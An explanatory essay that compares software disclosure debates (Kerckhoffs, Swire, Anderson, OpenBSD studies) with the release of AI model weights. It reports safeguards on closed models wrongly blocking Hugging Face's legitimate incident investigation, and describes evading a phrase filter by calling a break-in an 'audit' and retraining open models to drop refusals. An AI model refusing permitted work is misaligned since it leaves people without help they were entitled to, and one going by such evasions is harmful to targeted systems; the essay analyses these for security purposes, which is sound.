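# Security through obscurity, full disclosure and the release of AI models

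## Software bugs, model weights and the argument that links them

Security through obscurity means relying mainly on attackers' ignorance of how a system works to protect it. Computer-security specialists widely regard it as inadequate, a view they reached over several decades, often against pressure from industry. Over the same period, they developed customs for publishing the flaws they found. The most radical is full disclosure, which means publishing all details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes a profession that still disputes how and when to publish flaws but broadly agrees that openness tends to protect systems better than secrecy does.

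Since 2019, when the AI company OpenAI delayed the release of the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, researchers and companies have drawn on this experience to argue about AI models. In its simplest form, their argument compares models with software and claims that if openness makes software safer, then releasing models makes the world safer. The argument now matters to governments too. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that in July 2026 many large technology companies signed an open letter urging the United States not to ban freely downloadable models, though Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign.

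### A bug, an exploit and a patch

Suppose a small company sells appointment-booking software to three hundred clinics. A patient logs in to check her appointment and notices that the web address ends in a number, 4021. She mistypes it as 4022 and sees another patient's name, date of birth and reason for visiting. The software checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the booking belongs to that visitor.

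The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make a computer system do what its owner did not intend. An attacker who hears of it will write perhaps ten lines of code that log in with an ordinary account, count upwards from 1 and save every page. This code is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Hall and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two. The vulnerability is the flaw in the system rather than a particular attack on it, so hiding the system does not prevent a second person from finding the flaw and writing another exploit.

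The patient is honest and phones the company. A programmer spends an afternoon writing a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The patch adds a line that compares the owner of the booking with the visitor and refuses to show the page if they differ. A patch works only where it is installed. If the company runs the software for all three hundred clinics on its own servers, it installs the patch once and every clinic is protected that evening. If each clinic runs its own copy, the company has to send out a new version, and the ten-line script keeps working against any clinic that has not updated.

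Real cases often go about this smoothly. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that programmers can often produce a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that much software updates itself. Others take longer. Many applications include free components that other people maintain, and according to Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, each component needs its own patch and release, one after the other, before the application is safe.

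### Weights, hosted models and safeguards

The developers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, set up a very large calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, rather than writing the model line by line as a programmer writes booking software. A training process then adjusts those numbers, using enormous quantities of text, until the calculation produces useful answers. The resulting numbers are called weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Krikorian (2026) in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*. The weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, and can also alter it by continuing the training with examples of their own choosing.

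Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, using a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). The provider keeps the weights, receives every request, and can monitor, change or withdraw the model at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines without the developer's involvement.

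Specialists distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones, though journalists and politicians often call both "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the work. He classes Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models as open-weight, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as open source. Some releases fall in between, as when a developer publishes most of its data or gives a few chosen users access before everyone else. The dispute about release mostly concerns the weights, because they are enough to run the model and change it.

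Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. If somebody asks a hosted model to break into a particular clinic's booking system, its training may lead it to refuse. If it does not, a separate filter may recognise the request and block it, and the provider can close the account of a user who keeps trying. Anthropic runs checks of this kind for hacking and biological weapons, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. On a downloaded model, the filter operates only if the user chooses to run it, and there is no account to close. A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but the same digest reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

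Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

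A model that can find exploitable flaws in software has a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that would help a user cause serious harm. Training the model to refuse requests for such help adds a safeguard but leaves the capability in the weights.

### The argument in standard form

Advocates of release seldom spell out the whole argument. Shevlane and Dafoe found it in the reasons researchers gave, from 2019 onwards, for publishing text generators like GPT-2. The researchers said that malicious people would easily build their own, that knowledge of an attack helps in preparing defences, and that security through obscurity does not work. These points were all familiar from debates about software flaws. The full argument, including what it borrows from those debates, is as follows.

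- Premise 1. Secrecy does not keep dangerous knowledge from determined attackers, who will get it anyway.
- Premise 2. Openness lets many independent people find faults.
- Premise 3. Faults that people find get fixed, and the fixes reach those exposed.
- Conclusion. Defenders therefore gain more from openness than attackers do.
- Similarity step. Releasing a model is relevantly similar to the kinds of openness for which the conclusion holds, so defenders gain more from the release of a model than attackers do.

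Premise 1 is about how much harm openness does. If thieves would soon have discovered for themselves that they could count through the booking numbers, publishing the flaw helps them little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI models, that determined adversaries already reach the abilities of the best hosted models by wording requests to slip past the safeguards or by training their own model on a hosted model's answers. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, a signatory of the July letter, adds that a company can cut off only its own customers, and in his view the people whom opponents of release worry about were never customers. At most, Premise 1 shows that openness does little harm, not that it does any good.

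The benefit comes from the other two premises together. In the invented case, a patient found the flaw by doing something that none of the company's testers had thought to do. Premise 2 extends this to thousands of curious outsiders, some of them experts who can read the program's code. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the premise to models by listing, among the benefits of open weights, that outside researchers can audit a model for bugs and biases and compare the developer's claims with how the model behaves. But if the company had ignored the patient's call, her discovery would not have helped the clinics, and it would have harmed them if word had spread, so the argument also needs Premise 3. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, relied on that premise in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep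 it secure?*, where he said that everyone can see the vulnerabilities of open models and that seeing them also allows people to fix them.

The conclusion is only that openness helps defenders more than attackers, even though some attackers benefit, including some who would have found nothing by themselves.

The similarity step is an argument from analogy, so it is only as strong as the resemblance between the two cases in the respects relevant to the premises. The resemblance holds if attackers would get a comparable model some other way, if outsiders with the weights can find a model's flaws, and if someone can then fix those flaws for the people at risk. Other differences, such as software consisting of instructions and a model of numbers, matter only if they change whether one of these conditions is met.

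The word "faults" in Premises 2 and 3 is ambiguous, as it is in much of the debate. It may refer to faults in the model, such as a safeguard that is too easy to bypass, or to faults in other people's systems, such as the booking software, which defenders could find and repair with the model's help. People who argue for release on grounds of safety make claims about both kinds, sometimes in the same paragraph, but the two claims need separate evidence.

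### Four things that may be published

The word "openness" covers the publication of at least four different things. The booking software gives an example of each.

The company might publish the system's design, in this case the code of the booking program. Someone might publish a flaw in it by announcing that the program never checks who owns a booking. Someone might publish a tool for attacking others, such as the ten-line script, tidied up so that a person who cannot program can use it against any clinic. Or someone might publish a general capability, such as a model that can find flaws in a program nobody has examined before and write the exploits. The script does one thing to one product and stops working once the clinics have installed the patch, whereas the model could then be used on other products.

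The argument was developed for the first two, designs and flaws. Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose 1883 principle Hall and colleagues place at the start of the tradition, was writing about the design of military ciphers. Later disputes over disclosure were about flaws in particular products, where the three premises fit together closely. Publication tells the vendor about a specific fault it can fix, or pushes the vendor to fix it, and the people at risk are that product's users.

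Security specialists later extended the argument to attack tools, which both professional testers and criminals use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University on openness and AI, quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as saying that most of the security community thinks publishing such tools helps defenders more than it helps adversaries, who in many cases would obtain them anyway. The proceedings treat open models as a natural extension of that debate.

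A released model does not fit neatly under any one of the four headings. The weights reveal something of the system's design and let outsiders look for its flaws. They also give outsiders the model's capabilities, and a hazardous capability could harm people and organisations that do not use the model, such as a clinic that has never heard of it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly distinguish the parts of a research publication by whom they help: code mostly helps people who could not have worked it out from the paper, and weights mostly help people who could not have paid for the training.

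In 2026 it is easy to find both writers who accept the similarity step and writers who deny it. In April, after Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos, a model it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, Thomas (2026) responded in *Open Source, After Mythos* that once a technology becomes infrastructure, "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". Thomas called this the lasting lesson of open-source software. The claim combines Premise 2 with the similarity step. Thomas is IBM's senior vice president for software, and IBM has a large open-source business.

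Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, reject the comparison just as briefly, saying that the analogy between language models and software "does not hold in the context of security and trustworthiness". They argue that programmers write code for people to read and edit, and that a computer turns it into a working program cheaply and in the same way every time. Weights are not readable in that sense, training is expensive and does not give the same result twice, and nobody has a simple and robust way to patch a model. These objections apply to Premises 2 and 3 but not to Premise 1. Zingg and colleagues limit them to current models and tools, and expect that better methods of analysis may require a reassessment.

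## Kerckhoffs's principle and what it allows to be secret

Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German at a business school in Paris. In *La cryptographie militaire*, a long article on ciphers published in a French military journal, he was scathing about the systems that French professors recommended for use in war. He thought a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve most of them in under an hour. He described a coded telegram that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and a few hours later the officer had read the message.

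Two people who exchange a few letters, Kerckhoffs wrote, can choose among many ingenious tricks. An army needs a method that all its commanders can use for an unlimited time, and they cannot agree on a new one whenever they like. For an army he set six requirements:

1. The enemy cannot break the system in practice, even if it is breakable in mathematical theory.
2. The system needs no secrecy, and it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
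3. The correspondents can pass on and remember the key without written notes, and can change it at will.
4. The system works by telegraph.
5. One person can carry it and operate it.
6. It is easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs reported that everybody accepted the requirements on telegraphy, portability and ease of use, while the other three were in dispute. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that digital systems have since made the undisputed requirements largely irrelevant, while the disputed ones have lasted. Security specialists now use the name Kerckhoffs's principle for the requirement that a system be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern definition in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) says that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that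 everything else, including the method, should be considered public knowledge.

Kerckhoffs wanted the army to do without secrecy in the material part of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, but not in the key. The French army was using a code dictionary, which replaced words and phrases with numbers. Even if every officer who held a copy was honest, the enemy might capture a copy in battle, so in effect only commanders-in-chief could use it. Kerckhoffs gave the example of a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

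The requirement limits what a designer may rely on, so an army can meet it and still keep its manuals secret. Kerckhoffs wanted to go further, and urged the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly. He argued that officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer of the mistakes that reveal the key of even a good cipher.

### A worked cipher

Suppose two garrisons use the following method. They agree on a row of digits, and they move each letter of a message forward in the alphabet by the digit that falls under it, starting the row again when it runs out. The method is the design, and the row of digits is the key. With the key 3-1-4, the message SEND FOOD comes out like this:

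| Message | S | E | N | D | F | O | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Sent | V | F | R | G | G | S | R | E |

The receiving garrison moves every letter back by the same digits.

Now the enemy captures the manual, which explains the method but does not give the key. A clerk could try all 1,000 possible rows of three digits, so the cipher fails Kerckhoffs's requirement even though nobody has betrayed the key. A longer key helps, because there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible rows of twenty digits, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. But length alone is not enough. In a long message every twentieth letter moves by the same amount, so the enemy can sort the letters into twenty groups and count them. According to Kerckhoffs, about one letter in five in French is an E, so the most common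 letter in each group probably stands for E. A good design has to withstand this kind of analysis by an enemy who has read the manual.

Suppose instead that the enemy learns the key. The garrisons choose another, say 8-2-7, and SEND FOOD becomes AGUL HVWF. The enemy can still read any old messages it has intercepted, but the new ones are safe again, and the manual has not changed.

A neighbouring army uses no key. It moves every letter forward three places, and its only protection is that the enemy does not know this rule. An enemy who captures one manual can read every message the army has sent, and every new one until the army devises another method, prints new manuals and retrains its officers.

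Kerckhoffs considered a changeable key essential, but thought it a mistake to count on changing it during a long campaign. Some officers argued that a weak cipher was good enough if the key could change, because orders in war matter for only three or four hours. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as one from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has solved one message, it can instantly read every other message in the same key. Gantmann and Akhawe think people who cite the principle often forget that the key has to be replaceable.

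The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the requirement the starting assumption of a mathematical theory. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Under this definition, "three places forward" is a family with one member. It provides no secrecy, because the codebreaker has the same information as the legitimate reader.

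Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He answered that assuming they do is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run, since one should expect the enemy to find out any system eventually. He also showed that the theory can treat ignorance of the design as part of the key. If a codebreaker does not know which of three types of cipher the sender used, the type is an extra piece of key with three possible values. Hiding the type of cipher would therefore give the garrisons at most three times as many possible keys, whereas adding one digit to the key would give them ten times as many.

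*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one is lost, but a design is hard to vary. People who choose keys at random can also calculate how much work an enemy needs to guess one, but nobody can predict how hard a design will be to guess.

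### Obscurity as the main protection and as a layer

It can still make sense to hide the design as well as the key. Hall and colleagues, who are firm critics of security through obscurity, concede that hiding the design works in a technical sense. A designer who builds in every known protection and then declines to explain the system may make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. An online wiki article, also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. British codebreakers did not at first know how the keyboard connected to the machine's rotors, a part of the design that did not depend on the key. This made their work harder, but the Allies still broke Enigma.

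Specialists object to relying on the hidden design. To tell whether a system does so, one can ask what would happen if the secret got out. In the booking software with the missing check, the company could respond to the patient's phone call by removing the booking number from the web address. Anyone who inspected the traffic between browser and server could still find the number and count upwards from it. If the company does nothing else, obscurity is its main protection, and the clinics are exposed as soon as one person looks. If it also adds the missing check, a person who finds the numbers gains nothing, and hiding them does the clinics little harm.

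Even as one layer among several, obscurity has disadvantages. Hall and colleagues warn that it can create a false sense of security, so that an owner gradually comes to depend on it. It also shuts out honest outsiders who might have reported a fault. The delay it causes attackers will shrink if AI models learn to read closed software as easily as open code. Petitcolas generalizes Kerckhoffs's principle to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so an owner should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

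### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Armies keep much more than keys secret, and they are not obviously wrong to do so. Peter Swire, an American law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to explain why computer specialists and soldiers disagree about secrecy. He announced his article in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), a post to a mailing list devoted to full disclosure. He compared the slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships", and asked how disclosure could both improve and harm security.

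Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of the article, explains that Swire judges a disclosure by two effects. It may help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would not otherwise have seen. It may help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
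|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Shostack + Friends' blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the draft and called the model "semi-mathematical", because Swire ranks his factors as high or low without giving them numbers.

Swire had been working on the factors for some years. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the model, lists the following:

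- **Repetition:** whether the attacker is attacking for the first time or repeatedly.
- **Learning:** how much an attacker can learn from an attack.
- **Communication:** how far an attacker can pass on what he has learned.
- **Improvement:** whether openness leads the owner to strengthen the system over time.
- **Accountability:** whether openness makes the owner more answerable to others, for instance for obeying the law.

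Repetition, learning and communication determine how useful secrecy is to a system in its current form. Swire considers them together to judge how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Improvement and accountability concern how the system changes over time.

Almost every factor favours keeping a minefield's layout secret. The first soldier to cross it cannot practise beforehand. He finds a mine by stepping on it and may be unable to report its position, though comrades who are watching will avoid the spot. Between attacks the defenders can move the mines, much as they would change a cipher's key, so an old map becomes useless. Publishing the current map would greatly help the attackers but hardly help the defenders, because the army knows which of its soldiers need the map and can order them to study it.

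Widely used software is the opposite case. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze for good. A person who has only one copy and picks at random has eleven chances in twelve of ruining it. A person who can copy the program needs at most twelve attempts and can then post the answer online, which Swire compares to video-game players publishing ways past every obstacle almost as soon as a game comes out. Attacking software costs little and does not put the attacker in danger, and the US military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers when Swire wrote. The vendor also cannot share the details of a flaw only with its friends, because it may have to tell thousands or even millions of people to install the patch, and some of them will pass the news on. Disclosure therefore tells attackers little that they would not soon have learned,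 and it reaches defenders whom the vendor could not have told in private.

Swire's model allows some secrets even in widely used software. He uses "complete openness" to mean that outsiders know as much as insiders about how a system works, while passwords and keys stay hidden. He also makes an exception for surveillance. A burglar who falls into a covered pit learns where it is, and so do his friends, but he can walk past a hidden camera every night without discovering it.

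Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected the article's claim that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. He pointed out that people know whether someone has stolen their chair but may not know whether someone has hacked them. In a further exchange, Aitel (2004, *Security & Obscurity*) disputed the example of the program that freezes, arguing that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs. Swire replied that the program may be running on someone else's system, to which the attacker does not have continuous access.

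Others thought the paradox was less deep than Swire made it. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that people who favour disclosure have never recommended disclosing everything. CITP similarly argued that cryptographers also keep secrets but are very careful about which kind they rely on. An army cannot encrypt a troopship crossing an ocean, so it has to keep the route secret, even though the route is a design and not a key. CITP concluded that the military and cryptographers think more alike than they seem to, and that cryptographers have more options.

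### Are the weights a design or a key?

Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to an AI model requires deciding which part of the model counts as the design and which as the key. Hall and colleagues recommend that security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions, and what it does not protect. Whether the weights count as design or key depends on the threat being considered.

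Weights resemble the code dictionary, one of Kerckhoffs's own examples of the design. The dictionary was a large table that every user needed and that the army could not quickly replace, and weights are a large table of numbers that every computer running the model needs. If weights are part of the design, a well-built system should lose no security when the developer publishes them. For example, a hospital might use a language model to summarise letters from patients. An attacker with a copy of the same model can spend months searching for a prompt that makes it reveal other people's records. If the hospital has given the model access only to the letter it is summarising, no prompt will get him those records. If the model can open every record and the hospital relies on nobody finding such a prompt, the system fails Kerckhoffs's requirement.

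However, the requirement is a standard for people who build systems, and a particular system may not meet it. Kerckhoffs condemned the code dictionary because it could not survive capture. The army therefore needed to replace it, but had to keep it secret while officers were still using it. Similarly, even if model weights ought to be publishable without harm, publishing a particular set could still cause harm.

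Ordinary security usually has a clear line between how a system works and the private data that people put into it. Hall and colleagues mention that training a model blurs this line, a complication that ciphers do not have. The training data shapes how the model behaves, and outsiders can sometimes recover parts of that data. If a developer has trained a model on private letters, publishing the design may reveal some of them.

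A company that offers a hosted model treats the weights more like a key than like part of the design. It expects outsiders to know roughly how such models work, but it keeps the weights secret. If the weights are a key, the failure to prevent is theft, and keeping them secret is proper. It is not security through obscurity, just as it isn't when a bank keeps the combination of its safe secret.

Yet weights would make a poor key. When the garrisons change from 3-1-4 to 8-2-7, the old key opens only old messages. A developer whose weights are stolen can train a new model at great expense, but the thief can still use the old one. Garrisons can also limit the damage from a stolen key by using different keys in different places, whereas every computer that runs a given model normally holds the same weights, so one stolen copy is enough. Aitel's remark about the chair applies too, since a thief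 who copies a file leaves the original where it was. Weights protect as well as a good key only against guessing, because nobody will hit on billions of numbers by chance. But an attacker who needs the exact key to read the garrisons' messages does not need the exact weights, because a different model of similar ability will do the same work.

A hosted model is more like the troopship than the cipher. A developer that wants to sell the use of a model without giving up control of it has to protect a secret that is expensive to replace, because it has no cheaper one. The hosted service also has keys in the strict sense, the passwords and access codes it issues to customers, and it can cancel these one at a time.

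Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for protecting a system and its users from attackers, whether one treats a model's weights as the design or as the key. Much of the case for withholding weights is about protecting everyone else. In Kerckhoffs's example, the enemy wants to read the army's messages, so the army that uses the cipher is also the possible victim. But if a criminal downloads a model and uses it to break into a clinic, the victim is the clinic, and the model is working as its developer built it. The principle therefore does not help to decide who should have a system that people can use to attack others.

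Kerckhoffs was content for neighbouring countries to copy the French method and adopt it themselves. French codebreakers would then have found those countries' messages harder to read, a drawback of openness that he did not weigh. He may well have thought it small beside the benefit of a cipher that the whole French army could use. Anyone who extends his principle to hazardous capabilities has to show that the drawback is small there too.

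Hall and colleagues generally want to apply the lessons of security to AI, but when they discuss misuse they draw a parallel with encrypted messaging and Tor, a tool for using the internet anonymously, rather than using Kerckhoffs's principle. Criminals use both tools, but security specialists have overwhelmingly defended them because the same functions protect dissidents, journalists and victims of abuse. Hall and colleagues call even this parallel limited and say the judgement depends on context. They add that the fear of AI as a threat to human existence has no analogue in security.

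### Safeguards that users know about

Kerckhoffs's principle applies directly to safeguards, because a person who tries to get past a filter is attacking it. A provider should therefore assume that its users know how its refusals and filters work.

Suppose a hosted model has a filter that blocks requests to break into booking systems by looking for certain phrases. The filter works until someone discovers that it misses requests that call the job an audit. Swire's first three factors all work against the provider, because a user can try again with almost no effort, see each time whether the request got through, and quickly share the wording that worked. Swire's answer to Aitel, that an attacker may lack continuous access to a program on someone else's computer, helps the provider little here because the provider sells continuous access.

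Defences that only uninformed people have tried to break often fail once informed people try. For example, Hall and colleagues (2025) report that none of the techniques for making personal data anonymous proved perfect when researchers scrutinised them.

A sounder safeguard would depend on something that a user cannot get by learning the rules. For example, before helping anyone test a clinic's booking system for flaws, the provider could ask for proof that the clinic has agreed to the test. A criminal who reads that rule would still lack the clinic's permission. The proof serves as the key, and if a criminal steals one clinic's proof, the provider can cancel it without changing anything for other clinics.

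Secrecy can still be useful as an extra layer, and it is most useful in monitoring. If a provider watches how accounts behave over several weeks and closes some of them later, users cannot easily tell which request led to the closure. This works something like Swire's hidden camera. The provider can also keep changing its detection methods, as the army keeps moving its mines.

One serious argument for more secrecy concerns the numerical measures of good behaviour that developers use to train and check models. Hall and colleagues accept that publishing these measures may make them easier to game, so that disclosure makes the system itself less useful, and they know of no good analogue in security. They still think publishing the measures has important benefits, because outsiders who do not know them will have a seriously incomplete picture of how the system works.

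Proof of permission and monitoring both require a provider between the user and the model. It is much harder to build safeguards that hold when an adversary has the weights.

### The charge of security through obscurity

Since 2019, advocates of release have criticized limits on open models as security through obscurity. Whether that criticism is fair depends on the purpose of each limit.

The charge of security through obscurity is fair when a developer cites secrecy as the reason its own system is safe, as with the filter that works only while nobody knows about the word "audit". It is also fair against a hospital that considers its records safe merely because outsiders have not studied the model it uses. In both cases, the owner of a system under attack is relying on the attackers' ignorance.

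The charge of security through obscurity is mistaken when a limit is meant to keep people from using a hazardous capability, because such a limit can work by controlling access and need not rely on anyone's ignorance. Even if the developer has published a detailed description of a model, a person who cannot download the model still lacks it. A company can likewise publish the full design of a machine for cutting locks and still choose whom it sells the machine to. The charge has some force if the limit covers descriptions of the model as well as the weights, because the policy then depends on keeping people ignorant.

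People may also be suspicious of a developer's motives, since withholding model weights helps a company keep its customers. In a later article, Swire argued that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent assessments, whether disclosure helps security and whether it brings a competitive advantage, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A company's commercial interest in secrecy is therefore a good reason to examine its security argument closely, but it does not refute the argument.

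Shannon's assumption gives critics of these limits a stronger point. If we must assume that the enemy will eventually find out any system, it is prudent to expect that someone will steal the weights, train an equally capable model, or release one. A clinic that postpones its patches because the dangerous models are all behind a login is in much the same position as the army whose only rule was "three places forward". The clinic depends on a single secret that it does not control and cannot replace. Limiting access to the model may still be worthwhile as one layer of defence, provided that the clinic uses the time this gains to install the patches.

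## Whether more people inspecting a system makes it safer

Premise 2, that openness lets many independent people find faults, comes from a slogan about the Linux operating system, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond wrote it in *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on how volunteers built Linux over the internet, and named it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who began the project. It means that a project with enough testers and co-developers will quickly pin down almost every problem, and that the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond's explanation was that each new person uses the program and thinks about it differently, so a bug that baffles the main developer may be easy for someone else. Testers also hardly need to coordinate, so adding more of them does not slow the work down.

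Raymond's first version of Linus's law treated finding a problem and fixing it as one step. Torvalds objected that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder. The law therefore needs people who look, people who understand what they see, and someone who makes the repair. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who similarly warned that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

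Raymond's evidence was Linux, which he thought would have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs if the law were false. But that is mostly evidence about ordinary bugs. Some users complain when a program crashes, but the missing check in the booking software gave them no reason to, because every appointment still appeared on the right screen. People usually find vulnerabilities only by searching for them, and some of those people are attackers.

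### Anderson's tie between attack and defence

In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson asked whether attackers or defenders gain more when bugs become easier to find. He started from what engineers of safety-critical systems already knew, that they have to test a large program for at least 100,000 hours before they can expect it to run that long between failures.

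The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Testers soon find the bugs that many inputs trigger, and the rare ones linger. If a random test triggers a given bug with a small probability r, the bug survives t tests with a probability of about e<sup>−rt</sup>. Adding up what remains, over many bugs with widely different values of r, gives a failure rate that falls slowly, roughly as

E ≈ K/t

where E is the chance that the next test exposes a failure, t is the amount of testing so far, and K depends on how good the code was to begin with.

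Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times as hard to find. If the defenders have already done t hours of testing with the source, an attacker without it succeeds at a rate of only K/λt, so secrecy seems to help. But if the defenders also had to work without the source, their t hours were worth only t/λ. The two factors cancel, and the attacker's rate is K/t again. Anderson's formula gives the following figures for a program that defenders have tested for 10,000 hours, if K is 1 and λ is 5:

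| Defenders tested | Attackers search | Hours an attacker needs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| With the source | With the source | 10,000 |
| Without the source | Without the source | 10,000 |
| With the source | Without the source | 50,000 |
| Without the source | With the source | 2,000 |

Anderson thought that a vendor whose own staff test with the source, and whose customers never see it, would gradually lose the advantage of the 50,000 hours, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source soon do far more testing than a few dozen employees. The 2,000 hours apply when defenders have tested a program without the source and the source then leaks. Attackers then have an advantage until the defenders catch up.

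Some readers took Anderson's theorem to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the paper, rejects that reading and compares the theorem to one about auctions. In theory, several different kinds of auction earn the seller the same amount, yet when European governments auctioned mobile-phone licences, small differences in the rules produced huge differences in revenue. The auction theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions an auctioneer needs to watch. Anderson's theorem requires that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that they are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately.

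Several departures from these conditions favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Users of open systems may be more willing and able to report bugs. A vendor that controls all the information can also delay fixing a fault. Anderson knew of security vendors that shipped patches only after television publicity, and one company spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

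In other ways, openness favours the attacker. Volunteers mostly fix problems that irritate them, so they are unlikely to give the Linux drivers for smartcards as much attention as a hostile government might. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can search public source code for places where it works. Testing a closed program for the same weakness takes longer.

Rare bugs are a further problem for defenders, whether the source is public or not. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on its own. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is roughly one in a thousand. Adding more honest inspectors raises that chance very slowly. This conclusion assumes that the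 bugs are independent. If many share a cause, a single change to the programming tools can remove them together.

### The OpenBSD study

Some of the data Anderson called for already existed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla examined four operating systems and could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. That would mean that finding and fixing vulnerabilities hardly reduces the number left. The rate fell clearly only in Red Hat Linux, where other factors complicated the result. It did not fall in FreeBSD, although FreeBSD's source is also public.

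In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested whether the rate of vulnerability discovery falls over time in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security their priority. They reasoned that if the rate did not fall there, it would presumably not fall anywhere. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and used the project's complete record of changes to determine when each one entered the code and when it was fixed. Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the code.

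Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62 per cent) were already in the version with which the study began. The old code was no worse than the new, since at least 61 per cent of the code in the final version had not changed since 1998. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, one of which fitted the data acceptably. According to that model, the average wait for the next report had grown from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found roughly two-thirds of the original vulnerabilities.

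The improvement was slow. Half of the original vulnerabilities that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, and the true figure must be higher, since an unknown number remained undiscovered. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so a drop in reports might mean that there were fewer flaws or that fewer people were looking.

Later evidence supports the trend but doesn't settle what caused it. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities over 22 years and added 1,630 from Firefox. Both programs became more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better. Firefox's vulnerabilities had shorter lifespans on average, which Shi and colleagues tentatively attribute to its much larger developer community and its bug-tracking system. But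 Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities relative to its size. A larger community may find flaws sooner without making a program safer than one maintained by a small, careful team.

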